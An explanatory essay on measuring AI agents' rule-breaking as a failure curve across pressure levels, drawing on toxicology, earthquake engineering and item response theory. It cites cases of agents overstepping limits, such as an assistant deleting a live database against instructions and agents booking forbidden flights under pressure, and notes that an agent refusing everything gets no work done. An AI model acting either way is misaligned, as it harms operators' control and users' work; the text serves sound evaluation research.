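# Measuring how much pressure it takes before an AI agent breaks its rules

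## Why one failure rate is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, edit databases, send messages or run programs, and that takes many steps on its own towards a goal. Its developers and the organisation that uses it set rules for that work, such as not touching the live database or not spending money without approval. Agents sometimes break these rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

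Safety researchers usually report agent test results as a single figure, the share of test runs in which the agent broke a rule. They can instead raise the pressure on the agent in known steps and record how the chance of rule-breaking changes. Pressure here means anything in the agent's situation that increases the benefit of breaking a rule or the downside of following it, such as a deadline, a threat, an order or a blocked route to the goal. A violation is any act that the agent's rules or its operators forbid, and an agent gives way when it commits a violation under pressure.

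In one test in *Agentic Pressure* (2026), a travel-planning agent has a strict rule, "No air travel", and a customer who urgently needs to reach a destination. No permitted route gets the customer there in time, so the correct response is to refuse and explain why. *Agentic Pressure* counts a justified refusal as a success and hypothesizes that agents under pressure mistake refusal for failure and book the flight.

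### How a benchmark arrives at its number

*Boiling the Frog* (2026) is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The agent works in a simulated office with three tools, for listing a folder, reading a file and writing a file. A simulated colleague sends it between 4 and 20 requests in a row. The early requests ask for harmless edits, and a later one carries a risky instruction, except in some of the 157 sequences that serve as harmless controls. Software saves every file before and after each turn. A sequence counts as a strict failure only if the agent changes a file into an unsafe state defined in advance. Whether the agent agrees or objects in its replies does not affect the score.

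Many kinds of misbehaviour leave no such trace, which makes counts of them unreliable. Kim (2026), in *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, had three trained raters judge whether language models' answers to moral dilemmas had "collapsed", meaning that they no longer took the competing values into account. Pairs of raters agreed about 57% of the time, but their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only about 0.04 to 0.05. Collapse still followed a smooth, regular curve in Kim's data, so a good fit does not show that the quantity on the vertical axis is meaningful.

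Given a workable definition of a violation, the arithmetic is simple. Rabanser and colleagues define a compliance rate:

S = (1/N) × Σ 1[vᵢ = ∅]

N is the number of tasks, vᵢ is the set of rules the agent broke in task i, and the bracket equals 1 if that set is empty and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is 1 − S. Every task has equal weight regardless of how much pressure it involves, and a trivial breach counts as much as a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average score.

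A single failure rate also hides the effect of how the pressure is worded. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measures how often pressure makes small language models fail on factual questions, and compares a standard pressure script with twelve alternatives. Two people wrote six alternatives each, before any model had responded to them. On average, the alternatives produced lower failure rates than the standard script, by 13 percentage points for one model, 22 for another and 29 for a third. For the model with the 13-point difference, individual scripts ranged from 22 points below the standard script to 8 points above it. The samples were small (23 to 37 questions per model) and the failures were factual, so the differences may not be the same size for agents that break rules. But a tester who used only the standard script could not have seen that the failure rate depended on the wording.

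### Two agents that both score 10%

Suppose testers run two agents 100 times at each of five pressure levels, where level 1 is the mildest and level 5 the strongest.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Agent B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |

Each agent commits 50 violations in 500 runs, so a benchmark that reports only the last column would rank them as equal. In use, their failure rates would rarely match. Agent A fails 10% of the time under all conditions, while Agent B fails only at level 5, where it fails half the time. Agent B's overall failure rate is therefore 1% if level 5 makes up 2% of its work, and 30% if level 5 makes up 60%. The two agents have the same failure rate only when level 5 makes up 20% of the work, the share the testers happened to choose.

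Agent B therefore suits routine work in which strong pressure is rare, or in which the operator can recognise a level 5 situation and hand it to a person. Agent A is better where strong pressure is normal, but because it breaks a rule in one run out of ten, everything it does would need to be checked. Removing the pressure stops Agent B's violations but has no effect on Agent A's.

A second summary statistic helps only a little. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently an agent behaves by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. If each pressure level counts as a task and each run without a violation as a success, Agent A scores 0.64 and Agent B scores 0.80. But Agent B would also score 0.80 if its weak spot were level 1, and an operator would want to know which level it is.

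### The failure curve

The remedy is to keep the levels apart and plot the probability of a violation against pressure. This plot is the failure curve, also called a dose-response curve. Four features describe it:

- The baseline failure rate is the failure rate when there is no pressure.
- The threshold is the pressure at which the probability of a violation reaches a stated value, 50% unless another is given.
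- The slope is how fast the curve rises around the threshold.
- The ceiling is the failure rate at which the curve levels off under very strong pressure. It can lie below 100%, since an agent may keep a rule in some situations however hard anyone pushes.

The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − t)))

Here x is the pressure, t the threshold and k the slope. When x equals t, the exponential equals 1 and P is one half. The odds of a violation, P/(1 − P), equal exp(k(x − t)), so each extra unit of pressure multiplies the odds by exp(k). With k = 1, the chance of a violation rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4 units of pressure. With k = 4, the same rise takes about 1.1 units, so an agent that has followed its rules over a wide range of pressure starts breaking them most of the time after a small further increase.

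This short form has only two adjustable quantities. It forces the curve to start near zero at very low pressure and to end near 100%. A longer form frees both ends:

P(x) = b + (c − b) / (1 + exp(−k(x − t)))

The curve's floor is b and its ceiling is c. The floor is close to the baseline failure rate if the curve has barely begun to rise at zero pressure. In this version, t is the pressure level at which the curve is halfway between b and c, and a 50% threshold exists only if b is below 50% and c is above it. Agent A's curve is flat at 10%, so it has no 50% threshold in the tested range. Agent B's threshold is level 5. Its ceiling is unknown because nobody tested a level 6. Its whole rise happened between levels 4 and 5, so the slope is steep, but its exact value is unknown.

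Testers cannot recover these quantities from a single failure rate, because it is the average of P over the tested levels, which gives only one equation for two or four unknowns. Take the short formula with the threshold at level 3, and again test at levels 1 to 5. With k = 0.2, the failure rate rises from 40% at level 1 to 60% at level 5. With k = 3, it rises from 0.2% to 99.8%. Both curves average exactly 50%, because level 1 is as far below 50% as level 5 is above it, and levels 2 and 4 cancel in the same way. Every other slope gives the same average. To estimate all four quantities, testers need separate failure rates for at least four levels, and more than four if they also want to check that the logistic shape is right.

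A curve fitted to failures at different levels of pressure can forecast the failure rate for a whole class of situations and still predict individual runs poorly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports such a curve from 40,000 samples in which a language model was told to avoid a particular word. The paper defines pressure as the probability that the model would have produced the word without the instruction, which is narrower than pressure from deadlines or threats. Violations rose with pressure, and the curve closely fit the average rates in five pressure bands (R² = 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit). It fit single samples poorly, scoring 0.165 on a comparable measure.

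### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A failure curve describes a tendency. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces this distinction to work from 2023 and points out that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it.

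Failure rates easily mix an agent's willingness to break a rule with its ability to carry out the task. An agent that tried to make the forbidden change in *Boiling the Frog* but failed would leave no unsafe file behind, so it would pass. An agent that lost track of a rule in a long set of instructions might break it without any temptation. If the high-pressure tasks in a test are also longer and harder, pressure and difficulty will both raise the failure rate, and nobody will be able to tell how much each contributed. One solution is to make both following and breaking the rule easy. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving the agent a safe tool and a forbidden tool that serve the same purpose.

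Tendencies also differ from capabilities because they can be too strong as well as too weak for a task, while more capability does not hurt. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into its mathematics. When a moderate risk gives the best result, a reckless agent and one too cautious to take any risk both do badly. Similarly, an agent that refuses every request breaks no rules but gets nothing done. A failure curve is therefore hard to interpret without some record of how much permitted work the agent still completes, so *Agentic Pressure* reports a goal success rate beside its rule-keeping rate.

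### Who has argued for measuring this way

Researchers who attack image classifiers have long measured robustness by the smallest change to a picture that flips the classifier's decision. *ERTS* (Chaudhari, 2026) contrasts this practice with AI ethics benchmarks, which record a model's behaviour on a fixed set of cases but don't measure how little it would take to change that behaviour.

*PropensityBench* (November 2025) is the earliest work on agents discussed here to vary pressure by degrees. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind it, describes the quantity of interest as "how much pressure is withstood". *ReliabilityBench* (2026) proposes replacing a single score with a "reliability surface" whose dimensions are consistency, robustness and fault tolerance. Its stresses are reworded tasks and failing tools, which make the work harder but do not make breaking a rule more tempting. Rabanser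 and colleagues ask whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly, but their robustness measures divide accuracy under disturbance by accuracy without it. This ratio compares only two points, so it cannot show whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly between them.

Tiwari (2026) argues for a dose-response approach in *Evaluating Cultural Alignment as a Dose-Response Problem*, a blog post on whether a model's answers fit a local culture. Tiwari writes that pass-or-fail grading is "actively throwing away information", though the post's experiment used one small model. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* that aggregate scores can hide gradual degradation.

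Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the fullest formal treatment. They object that tests of tendencies "collapse behaviour into a single summary statistic" that shifts with the mix of situations in the benchmark, so they instead estimate where a model lies on a scale that does not depend on the mix. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks the researchers had held back, which is the best evidence so far that such a scale measures something in the model. But the four tendencies they studied were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. Nobody in this group appears to have asked for baseline, threshold, slope and ceiling together for agents that break rules.

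### When a plain failure rate is enough

If a share wᵢ of an agent's real work arrives at pressure level i, and P(xᵢ) is its failure rate at that level, then its failure rate in use is the sum of wᵢP(xᵢ) over the levels. When the test contains the levels in those same shares, the overall failure rate on the test equals that sum. A company that replays a fair sample of last month's requests to a new agent, with the same tools and permissions, can therefore forecast the agent's failure rate in use without measuring the curve of failure rate against pressure.

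A single rate is also enough to choose between two agents if one fails less often at every level, because then no mix of levels can reverse the ranking. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues accept that single scores are informative for monitoring too. For example, if the failure rate on an unchanged test climbs from 2% to 6% after an update, something has gone wrong, whatever the shape of the curve.

Testers also need several times as many runs to measure each point on the curve as precisely as the overall failure rate. With 500 runs, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of Agent A's overall 10% is about 1.3 percentage points. With only 100 runs at each level, the standard error is 3 points for Agent A at any one level and 5 points for Agent B's 50% at level 5.

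It is hard to match a test to the conditions of real use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that benchmarks may leave out the tools, users, permissions and incentives that determine how a system behaves elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and unstandardised, and warns that some problems may appear only in real use. An operator who does not know how often strong pressure will arise can still apply several guesses for the shares wᵢ to a failure curve and see how much the overall failure rate changes. For Agent B, a share of 2% at level 5 gives a failure rate of 1%, and a share of 20% gives 10%.

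## How engineers and toxicologists find a breaking point

Toxicologists get a failure curve by giving a poison at several doses and counting the deaths at each, and earthquake engineers get one by shaking computer models of buildings at several intensities and counting the collapses. Both fields work with yes-or-no outcomes, as testers of AI agents do, and have long-established methods for choosing the levels, fitting the curve and judging how much to trust it.

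### Each subject has its own tolerance

A dose of insecticide that kills one beetle may not kill another. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, explained this by assuming that each individual has its own lethal dose, the smallest dose that kills it. The death rate at 2 mg is then the share of beetles whose lethal dose is 2 mg or less, so the curve of deaths against dose shows how susceptibility varies between individuals.

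Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, calls this individual limit the tolerance. If f(λ) is the density of tolerances at dose λ, the share of the population that responds to a dose d is:

F(d) = ∫₀ᵈ f(λ) dλ

F, the cumulative distribution of tolerances, is an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first because few individuals have very low tolerances, fastest where tolerances are most common, and slowly again near the top.

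The median effective dose, or ED50, is the dose of a poison that produces a given response in half the population. Toxicologists call it the LD50 when the response is death. It corresponds to the 50% threshold of an AI agent's failure curve. Toxicologists once described a poison by its "minimal lethal dose", but Finney objects that the lowest lethal dose in a sample depends on the sample's size, since a larger sample may well contain a more sensitive animal. The ED50 avoids this problem. Two poisons can have the same ED50 but differ in how widely tolerances spread around it, so a full description also needs the spread.

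### The probit model

Tolerances usually have a lopsided distribution, because a few insects survive doses far above those that kill most of the others. Bliss and Finney therefore work with the logarithm of the dose, on which every doubling is a step of the same size. On this scale the distribution is often close to the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. If x is the log dose, μ the mean log tolerance and σ the standard deviation, then:

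P(x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations from its mean. It equals 16% at z = −1, 50% at z = 0 and 84% at z = 1.

Bliss turned this curve into a straight line by converting each percentage into a "probit", short for probability unit. The probit is z plus 5, and the 5 is added only to avoid negative numbers when calculating by hand. A response of 50% has a probit of 5, and a response of 84% is about 6. The probits follow the line Y = 5 + (x − μ)/σ when plotted against log dose. The line crosses 5 at the median, and its slope is 1/σ.

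Finney illustrates the method with an experiment in which Martin sprayed batches of aphids with rotenone, a plant-derived insecticide:

| Concentration (mg per litre) | Aphids | Affected | Share | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 50 | 6 | 12% | 3.82 |
| 3.8 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 4.56 |
| 5.1 | 46 | 24 | 52% | 5.05 |
| 7.7 | 49 | 42 | 86% | 6.08 |
| 10.2 | 50 | 44 | 88% | 6.18 |

Even in this experiment, the researchers had to decide what counted as a failure. They classed an aphid as "affected" if it was dead, dying or unable to walk more than a few steps. The probits lie close to a straight line when plotted against log concentration. Finney estimates the median effective concentration at 4.85 mg per litre, with a standard error of 0.25.

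With batches much smaller than these, the levels can come out in the wrong order. Finney cites a calculation by Trevan for two batches of five animals, one given a dose that affects 25% of the population and the other a dose that affects 75%. The higher dose produces more responses in only 92% of trials. The two batches tie in nearly 6%, and the lower dose produces more responses in 2%.

The probit curve, Φ(z), and the logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−1.7z)), differ by less than one percentage point everywhere, but the relative difference is large in the tails. At z = −3, the probit model gives a failure rate of 0.13% and the logistic model 0.6%. Data from the middle of the curve, where the two are almost the same, can rarely show which is right. Finney advises anyone who needs an extreme point, such as the dose that kills 99%, to test close to it, because a fitted curve can be badly wrong beyond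 the tested range. The same advice applies to an operator who needs an agent to fail less than once in a thousand runs.

### Failures that happen without any dose

Some insects die during an experiment whether or not anyone sprays them. If b is the share that would die anyway, and the poison acts independently on the rest, the total death rate is:

P(x) = b + (1 − b)F(x)

This is the four-quantity curve for AI agents with its ceiling set at 100%. Solving for F gives what toxicologists call Abbott's formula, F = (P − b)/(1 − b). In one of Finney's examples, 21 of 129 unpoisoned grain beetles were affected, and he set b at 17%. The weakest spray of one poison affected 46% of the beetles, so the poison alone would have affected (0.46 − 0.17)/0.83, or about 35%, of them.

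For an agent, b is the baseline failure rate. If the agent breaks a rule in 10% of runs without pressure and in 55% of runs at level 4, pressure accounts for violations in half of the runs that would otherwise have had none. The correction assumes that baseline failures and failures caused by pressure are independent, which is doubtful if the high-pressure tasks are also longer. It also needs a good estimate of b, so testers should do enough runs without pressure. Finney shows that even a baseline of 5% can considerably reduce the information in results from low doses, because the poison doesn't cause all of the deaths at those doses.

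### The up-and-down procedure

Testing whole batches at fixed doses uses up many animals at doses far from the median. The up-and-down procedure, which Dixon and Mood described in 1948, tests one subject at a time and uses each result to choose the next dose. The OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), a guideline from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, sets out a version for chemicals:

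1. Start one step below the best available estimate of the LD50, or at 175 mg per kilogram of body weight if there is no estimate.
2. Dose one animal, normally a female rat, and observe it for up to 48 hours.
3. If it survives, give the next animal about 3.2 times the dose. If it dies, divide the dose by 3.2.
4. Stop when three animals in a row survive the highest permitted dose, or when the outcome switches between survival and death five times within six consecutive animals. Otherwise, stop once at least four animals have followed the first switch and a statistical check shows that the estimate has settled. No test uses more than 15 animals.
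5. Calculate the LD50 that makes the observed pattern of survivals and deaths most probable.

Suppose the first rat survives 175 mg, the second dies at 550 mg, the third survives 175 mg, and the next three continue the pattern. The outcome has switched five times in six animals, so the test ends. The most probable LD50 is halfway between the two doses on the log scale, at about 310 mg.

If three animals in a row survive the top dose, usually 2,000 mg, the laboratory reports only that the LD50 is above that dose. Statisticians call such an observation censored. A run of an AI agent is likewise censored if it ends without a violation, because the breaking point is above the highest level of pressure the testers applied.

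The procedure finds the median with few tests but gives little information about the slope. Finney works through 50 simulated tests from a population with a median of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The estimates were close, at 1.98 and 0.16, but the 95% limits for the standard deviation ran from 0.11 to 0.33. The OECD procedure does not estimate the standard deviation from so few animals and uses a standard value unless the laboratory has a better one. Its estimates are also biased towards the starting dose, which is one reason for starting low.

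A small change makes the procedure target a failure rate below 50%. To find the level at which an agent fails 10% of the time, a tester steps down after every violation. After a clean run, the tester steps up with probability 1/9 and otherwise repeats the level. Steps up and down are equally likely when (1 − P)/9 = P, where P is the probability of a violation, which gives P = 10%. Christensen and Novik (2026) compared this "biased coin" design with the standard one in simulations in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials*. The biased coin design generally gave more accurate estimates after 30 trials, but they recommend about 100 trials for a reliable margin of error.

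### Why "the level at which it first broke" is a poor measure

Christensen and Novik criticize a widely used United Nations test for explosives. To measure sensitivity to friction, the operator starts at a high load and lowers it until six trials in a row produce no explosion. The limiting load is the lowest load that caused at least one explosion. A material counts as sensitive if its limiting load is below 80 newtons.

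Christensen and Novik tested one sample of the explosive PETN in two ways, both of which the manual permits. With the manual's default loads, the limiting load was 80 newtons, which classified the material as insensitive. When they added all the intermediate loads the apparatus allows, it was 48 newtons, which classified the material as sensitive. The extra loads gave the material more chances to explode and changed where six trials in a row could occur without an explosion, so the result depended on the spacing of the loads as well as on the explosive. The median does not have this problem, because tests with different spacings estimate the same quantity.

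A statement that an agent "first broke at level 4" has the same weakness, because the result depends on how many levels the testers used and how many times they tried each one.

### Fragility curves

Toxicologists apply one poison to many different animals. Earthquake engineers do the reverse and subject one structure to many different ground motions, which is closer to testing one agent in many situations. Two earthquakes of equal measured intensity can shake a building in different rhythms, and only one of them may bring it down. A fragility curve gives the probability of collapse, or of any other failure defined in advance, at each intensity. Baker (2015), in *Efficient analytical fragility function fitting using dynamic structural analysis*, gives its usual form:

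P(failure | x) = Φ(ln(x/θ)/β)

Here x is the shaking intensity, often in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The median capacity θ is the intensity at which half of the ground motions cause failure, and β is the spread of capacities on the natural-log scale. The formula is the probit model with μ = ln θ and σ = β.

Take a building with θ = 0.6 g and β = 0.4:

- At 0.3 g, ln(0.3/0.6)/0.4 = −1.73, and the probability of failure is about 4%.
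- At 0.6 g, the logarithm is zero, and the probability is 50%.
- At 0.9 g, ln(0.9/0.6)/0.4 = 1.01, and the probability is about 84%.

Engineers can combine this curve with the yearly frequency of each intensity to estimate how often the building will collapse.

### Fitting the curve to yes-or-no outcomes

The standard way to find θ and β is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. If nⱼ ground motions at intensity xⱼ cause zⱼ collapses, and the curve gives a collapse probability pⱼ at that intensity, the likelihood is:

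L(θ, β) = Πⱼ (nⱼ choose zⱼ) · pⱼ^zⱼ · (1 − pⱼ)^(nⱼ − zⱼ)

Suppose an engineer tries ten ground motions at each of three intensities and sees no collapses at 0.3 g, five at 0.6 g and eight at 0.9 g. A curve with θ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 makes this outcome more than 100 times as probable as a curve with θ = 0.9 and the same β. A computer compares pairs of θ and β in this way until it finds the pair that makes the outcome most probable.

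Baker warns against the seemingly simpler method of least squares, which picks the curve that minimises the squared gaps between observed and predicted percentages. With 40 ground motions, a predicted collapse rate of 10% and an observed rate of zero differ by ten points, as do a predicted 60% and an observed 50%. But the first gap is much less likely to arise by chance. If the true rate is 10%, zero collapses in 40 will occur only about 1.5% of the time, while if it is 60%, 20 or fewer will occur about 13% of the time. Least squares treats the two gaps as equal and so tends to overstate failures at low intensities. For AI agents, this would distort the mild-pressure part of the curve, where most routine work may lie.

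### Scaling one earthquake upwards

In incremental dynamic analysis, engineers scale a recorded ground motion to a series of intensities and calculate a building's response to each, starting from an undamaged model every time. The intensity at which the model first collapses is the building's capacity for that ground motion. *Incremental Dynamic Analysis* (Vamvatsikos and Cornell, 2002) set out a common framework for the method. Sfahani and Kusz review its shortcomings but say it is still the main technique for deriving fragility curves from simulations.

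Each ground motion contributes one capacity. If four of them cause collapse at 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 g, the average of the logarithms gives θ ≈ 0.60 g, and their standard deviation gives β ≈ 0.36. Ground motions that don't cause collapse even at xₘₐₓ, the highest intensity the engineer is willing to try, are censored. The engineer must not drop them or count them as collapses at xₘₐₓ. In the likelihood, each contributes the probability that the structure survives xₘₐₓ, 1 − Φ(ln(xₘₐₓ/θ)/β).

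The main alternative uses a few fixed intensities, with a different set of ground motions at each. Baker compared the two approaches by generating artificial results from a known curve (θ = 1, β = 0.4) and re-estimating it 1,000 times. The last two columns of the table show the typical error as a percentage of the average estimate.

| Method | Structural analyses | Error in θ | Error in β |
|---|---|---|---|
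| Incremental, 20 ground motions | 227 | 9% | 16% |
| Incremental, stopped once half had caused collapse | 184 | 10% | 26% |
| Fixed, 45 ground motions at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 | 135 | 6% | 20% |
| Fixed, 30 ground motions at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 | 90 | 8% | 26% |
| Fixed, 45 ground motions at 0.5 and 1.2 | 90 | 7% | 40% |

Baker concludes that three fixed levels with 45 ground motions did best on every measure, but the figures show that full incremental analysis estimated the spread more precisely, using many more analyses. Fixed levels save effort by avoiding very mild shaking that almost never causes collapse. The engineer must already have a rough idea of the curve to choose the levels well, so Baker suggests starting at one estimated level and using the results to choose the next.

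Baker also doubts that a moderate earthquake scaled up to an extreme intensity resembles a real extreme earthquake. Scaling up the pressure on an AI agent presents a similar problem. A mild reminder about a deadline, made ten times more urgent, may not read like anything a real manager would write.

### Proof loads and safety factors

Engineers often need to know only that a structure is strong enough. To check this, they apply a proof load, which is somewhat higher than any load they expect in service. If a crane lifts 125% of its rated load without damage, they know its capacity is above that, and the crane is still fit for use. Loading a structure until it collapses measures its capacity exactly but destroys it, so the result is useful only for judging others of the same kind.

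Passing a proof test is strong evidence that a crane can bear the load, because its capacity changes little between lifts. An AI agent's behaviour can change between identical runs because language models normally choose their words partly at random. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of runs at level 3 will pass a single proof test at that level 90% of the time, but it will pass 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. Thirty clean runs are therefore fair evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. They are weak evidence that it is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would produce them 74% of the time.

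A safety factor is the ratio of a structure's capacity to the load expected in service. A building with a median capacity of 0.6 g that faces shaking of 0.3 g has a safety factor of 2. Its probability of failure is about 0.03% if β is 0.2, 4% if β is 0.4 and 12% if β is 0.6. Engineers usually allow for this by calculating the factor from a low estimate of capacity instead of the median. Similarly, an agent with a high threshold can still break its rules under much lower pressure if the slope is shallow.

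### Step-stress tests and accumulated damage

A part that lasts for years under normal loads is slow to test. In a step-stress test, engineers put one specimen under a load for a set time, then raise the load and repeat until it breaks. This saves time and specimens, but damage from each step carries over into the next.

Miner's rule is the simplest way to account for that damage. If a part would survive Nᵢ cycles at load i and has been through nᵢ, it has used up a fraction nᵢ/Nᵢ of its life, and it fails when the fractions add up to 1. Suppose a fresh part lasts 1,000 cycles at a low load and 100 at a high one. After 500 cycles at the low load, it will last only 50 at the high load. An engineer who ignored the low-load cycles would conclude that a fresh part lasts 50 cycles at the high load, half the true number. Engineers can also overestimate durability, because some steels grow stronger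 when the load rises gradually, an effect known as coaxing.

Finney describes two similar procedures in toxicology. In one, researchers slowly infused digitalis, a heart drug, into anaesthetised cats until they died. Because the drug takes time to act, a cat may receive more than its lethal dose before it dies, which makes its tolerance look too high. In the other, each animal receives a series of separate doses, with time to recover between them. Finney accepts this method only if earlier doses don't change the animal's resistance to later ones, a condition he says "severely limits its applicability".

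A ramp test of an AI agent raises the pressure step by step within one run, so it is a kind of step-stress test. Earlier demands and the agent's own refusals remain in the text it is working from, and they could make a later violation more or less likely. In a fixed-level test, each run starts afresh at a single pressure level, so nothing carries over. Incremental dynamic analysis is a series of fixed-level tests, even though the intensity rises from one run to the next.

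### What changes when the subject is an AI agent

A toxicologist who sees a rat survive 175 mg cannot find out whether the same dose would have killed it on another day, although Finney accepts that an individual's tolerance varies from one occasion to another. Testers of an AI agent, however, can restore its files and instructions to their original state and run the same situation thousands of times, so they can separate chance within one situation from differences between situations.

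Suppose an agent fails in 50% of all runs at some pressure level. It might have a 50% chance of failing in every situation, or it might always fail in half of the situations and never in the rest. If pᵢ is the failure rate in situation i and p̄ is the average over situations, then:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The first term on the right measures chance within situations, and the second measures differences between situations. The total is 0.25 in both cases, but it comes entirely from chance in the first case and entirely from differences between situations in the second. If the agent always fails in certain situations, the operator can hand those to a person, as with Agent B at level 5. If every situation carries a 50% chance of a violation, the operator has no particular situations to filter out, and ten independent attempts at any one task will produce at least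 one violation 99.9% of the time.

The same split applies to the curve. Suppose the failure rate in situation i is Φ((x − tᵢ)/s), and the thresholds tᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The average curve is then Φ((x − μ)/√(s² + τ²)). With s = 0.3 and τ = 0.4, its spread is 0.5, so it is flatter than the curve for any single situation. A toxicologist who can dose each animal only once can estimate only this combined spread, but an agent tester can estimate s and τ separately by repeating each situation.

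Rerunning an agent is easy, so it is also easy to overestimate how much evidence the runs provide. Finney warns that insects from a single brood resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated insects. The same is true of repeated runs of one situation. For example, suppose an agent fails 20% of the time in half of all possible situations and 80% of the time in the other half. If a test draws 20 situations at random and runs each 50 times, the standard error of the overall failure rate is about 6.8 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 runs as unrelated would give 1.6 points. Reducing the error requires more situations, because more runs of the same 20 would barely help.

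Randomness also makes incremental dynamic analysis less reliable when applied directly to agents. A building model produces the same result every time for the same ground motion, so the first collapse marks a definite capacity. Suppose an agent fails in 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90% of fresh runs at levels 1 to 5. A tester who makes one run at each level and stops at the first violation will have stopped by level 3 about 32% of the time, although the failure rate at level 3 is only 20%. The figure is higher because the agent could also fail at levels 1 and 2, even though no damage carried over between runs. Testers can avoid this error by running every level many times, regardless of the results at lower levels.

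The analogy is weakest in its units, because load and dose have physical units and pressure on an AI agent does not. A threshold of "level 3.5" therefore has no meaning outside the test that defined the levels. Even for doses measured in milligrams, Finney warns that an LD50 from a London laboratory may not hold in New York, where the animals have a different ancestry and diet. Its standard error covers only repetition under the same conditions. He considers the relative toxicity of two related poisons more likely to carry over, though he notes that this is an empirical finding and does not follow from statistical theory. For AI agents, the corresponding comparison is between two agents that face the same situations at the same levels.

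## Item response theory: putting agents and test situations on one scale

Like pressure on an agent, the difficulty of an exam question has no physical unit. Psychologists who wanted to compare pupils across different exams worked out difficulty from the answers. A question is hard if able pupils often get it wrong, and a pupil is able if they often get hard questions right. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimates ability and difficulty together and places them on one scale. In a test of AI agents, the agent is the test-taker, each item is a test situation at a particular pressure level, and a correct answer is a run in which the agent holds, meaning it commits no violation.

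### The Rasch model

The simplest of these models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each agent a strength r and each situation a demand d. It assumes that the odds of holding are r/d, so an agent that is twice as strong has twice the odds, and a situation that is twice as demanding halves them. Writing θ for ln r and b for ln d makes the log odds θ − b, which gives:

P(holds) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

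Here θ is the agent's resistance and b is the situation's difficulty. An agent with θ = 1 keeps to its rules 88% of the time at b = −1, 50% of the time at b = 1 and 12% of the time at b = 3.

The probability of a violation is 1 − σ(θ − b), which equals 1/(1 + exp(−(b − θ))). This is the short logistic failure curve with b as the pressure, θ as the threshold and a slope of 1. An agent's resistance θ is therefore the item difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of a violation. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every θ and every b changes no probability.

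One reason the Rasch model has a special status among measurement models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models*, is that a comparison of two agents does not depend on the situations used. If agents C and D face the same situation, the probability that C holds and D gives way is exp(θ_C − b) divided by (1 + exp(θ_C − b))(1 + exp(θ_D − b)). The reverse outcome has the same denominator, with exp(θ_D − b) as the numerator. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(θ_C − θ_D), which does not include the situation's difficulty, b. If C alone held in 60 situations and D alone held in 20, the estimated gap in resistance is ln 3, or about 1.1, however hard the situations were.

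In the Rasch model, the number of situations in which an agent held contains all the information about its θ. Agents A and B each committed 50 violations in the same 500 runs, so the model gives them the same resistance. It assumes that all agents have equally steep failure curves, so it cannot represent the difference between an agent that fails 10% of the time at every level and one that fails only at level 5.

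### Discrimination

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

P(holds) = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination (a) is how sharply an item separates agents whose resistance is just above its difficulty from those just below. An agent with θ = 1 facing an item with b = 3 keeps its rules 12% of the time if a = 1 and 2% if a = 2. Violations on items with high discrimination also affect the estimate of θ more. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates.

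In this model, a describes the situation rather than the agent, so it can't stand in for k, the slope of an agent's failure curve. Testers who expect some agents to weaken gradually and others to give way suddenly need to give each agent its own slope in addition to a. Some evidence suggests that models differ in this way. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 language models grade students' science answers. Models with similar overall accuracy differed considerably in how fast their accuracy fell as the answers became harder to grade. Their rates of decline on one set of answers correlated at 0.84 with their rates on another, so the rate appears to be a fairly stable property of a model, at least for grading.

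### Estimating resistance and difficulty together

The raw data form a table with a row for each agent, a column for each situation, and a 1 wherever the agent held. The estimates are the values of θ, b and a that make this table most probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, find them by alternating between agents and items:

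1. Start with rough guesses for all the quantities.
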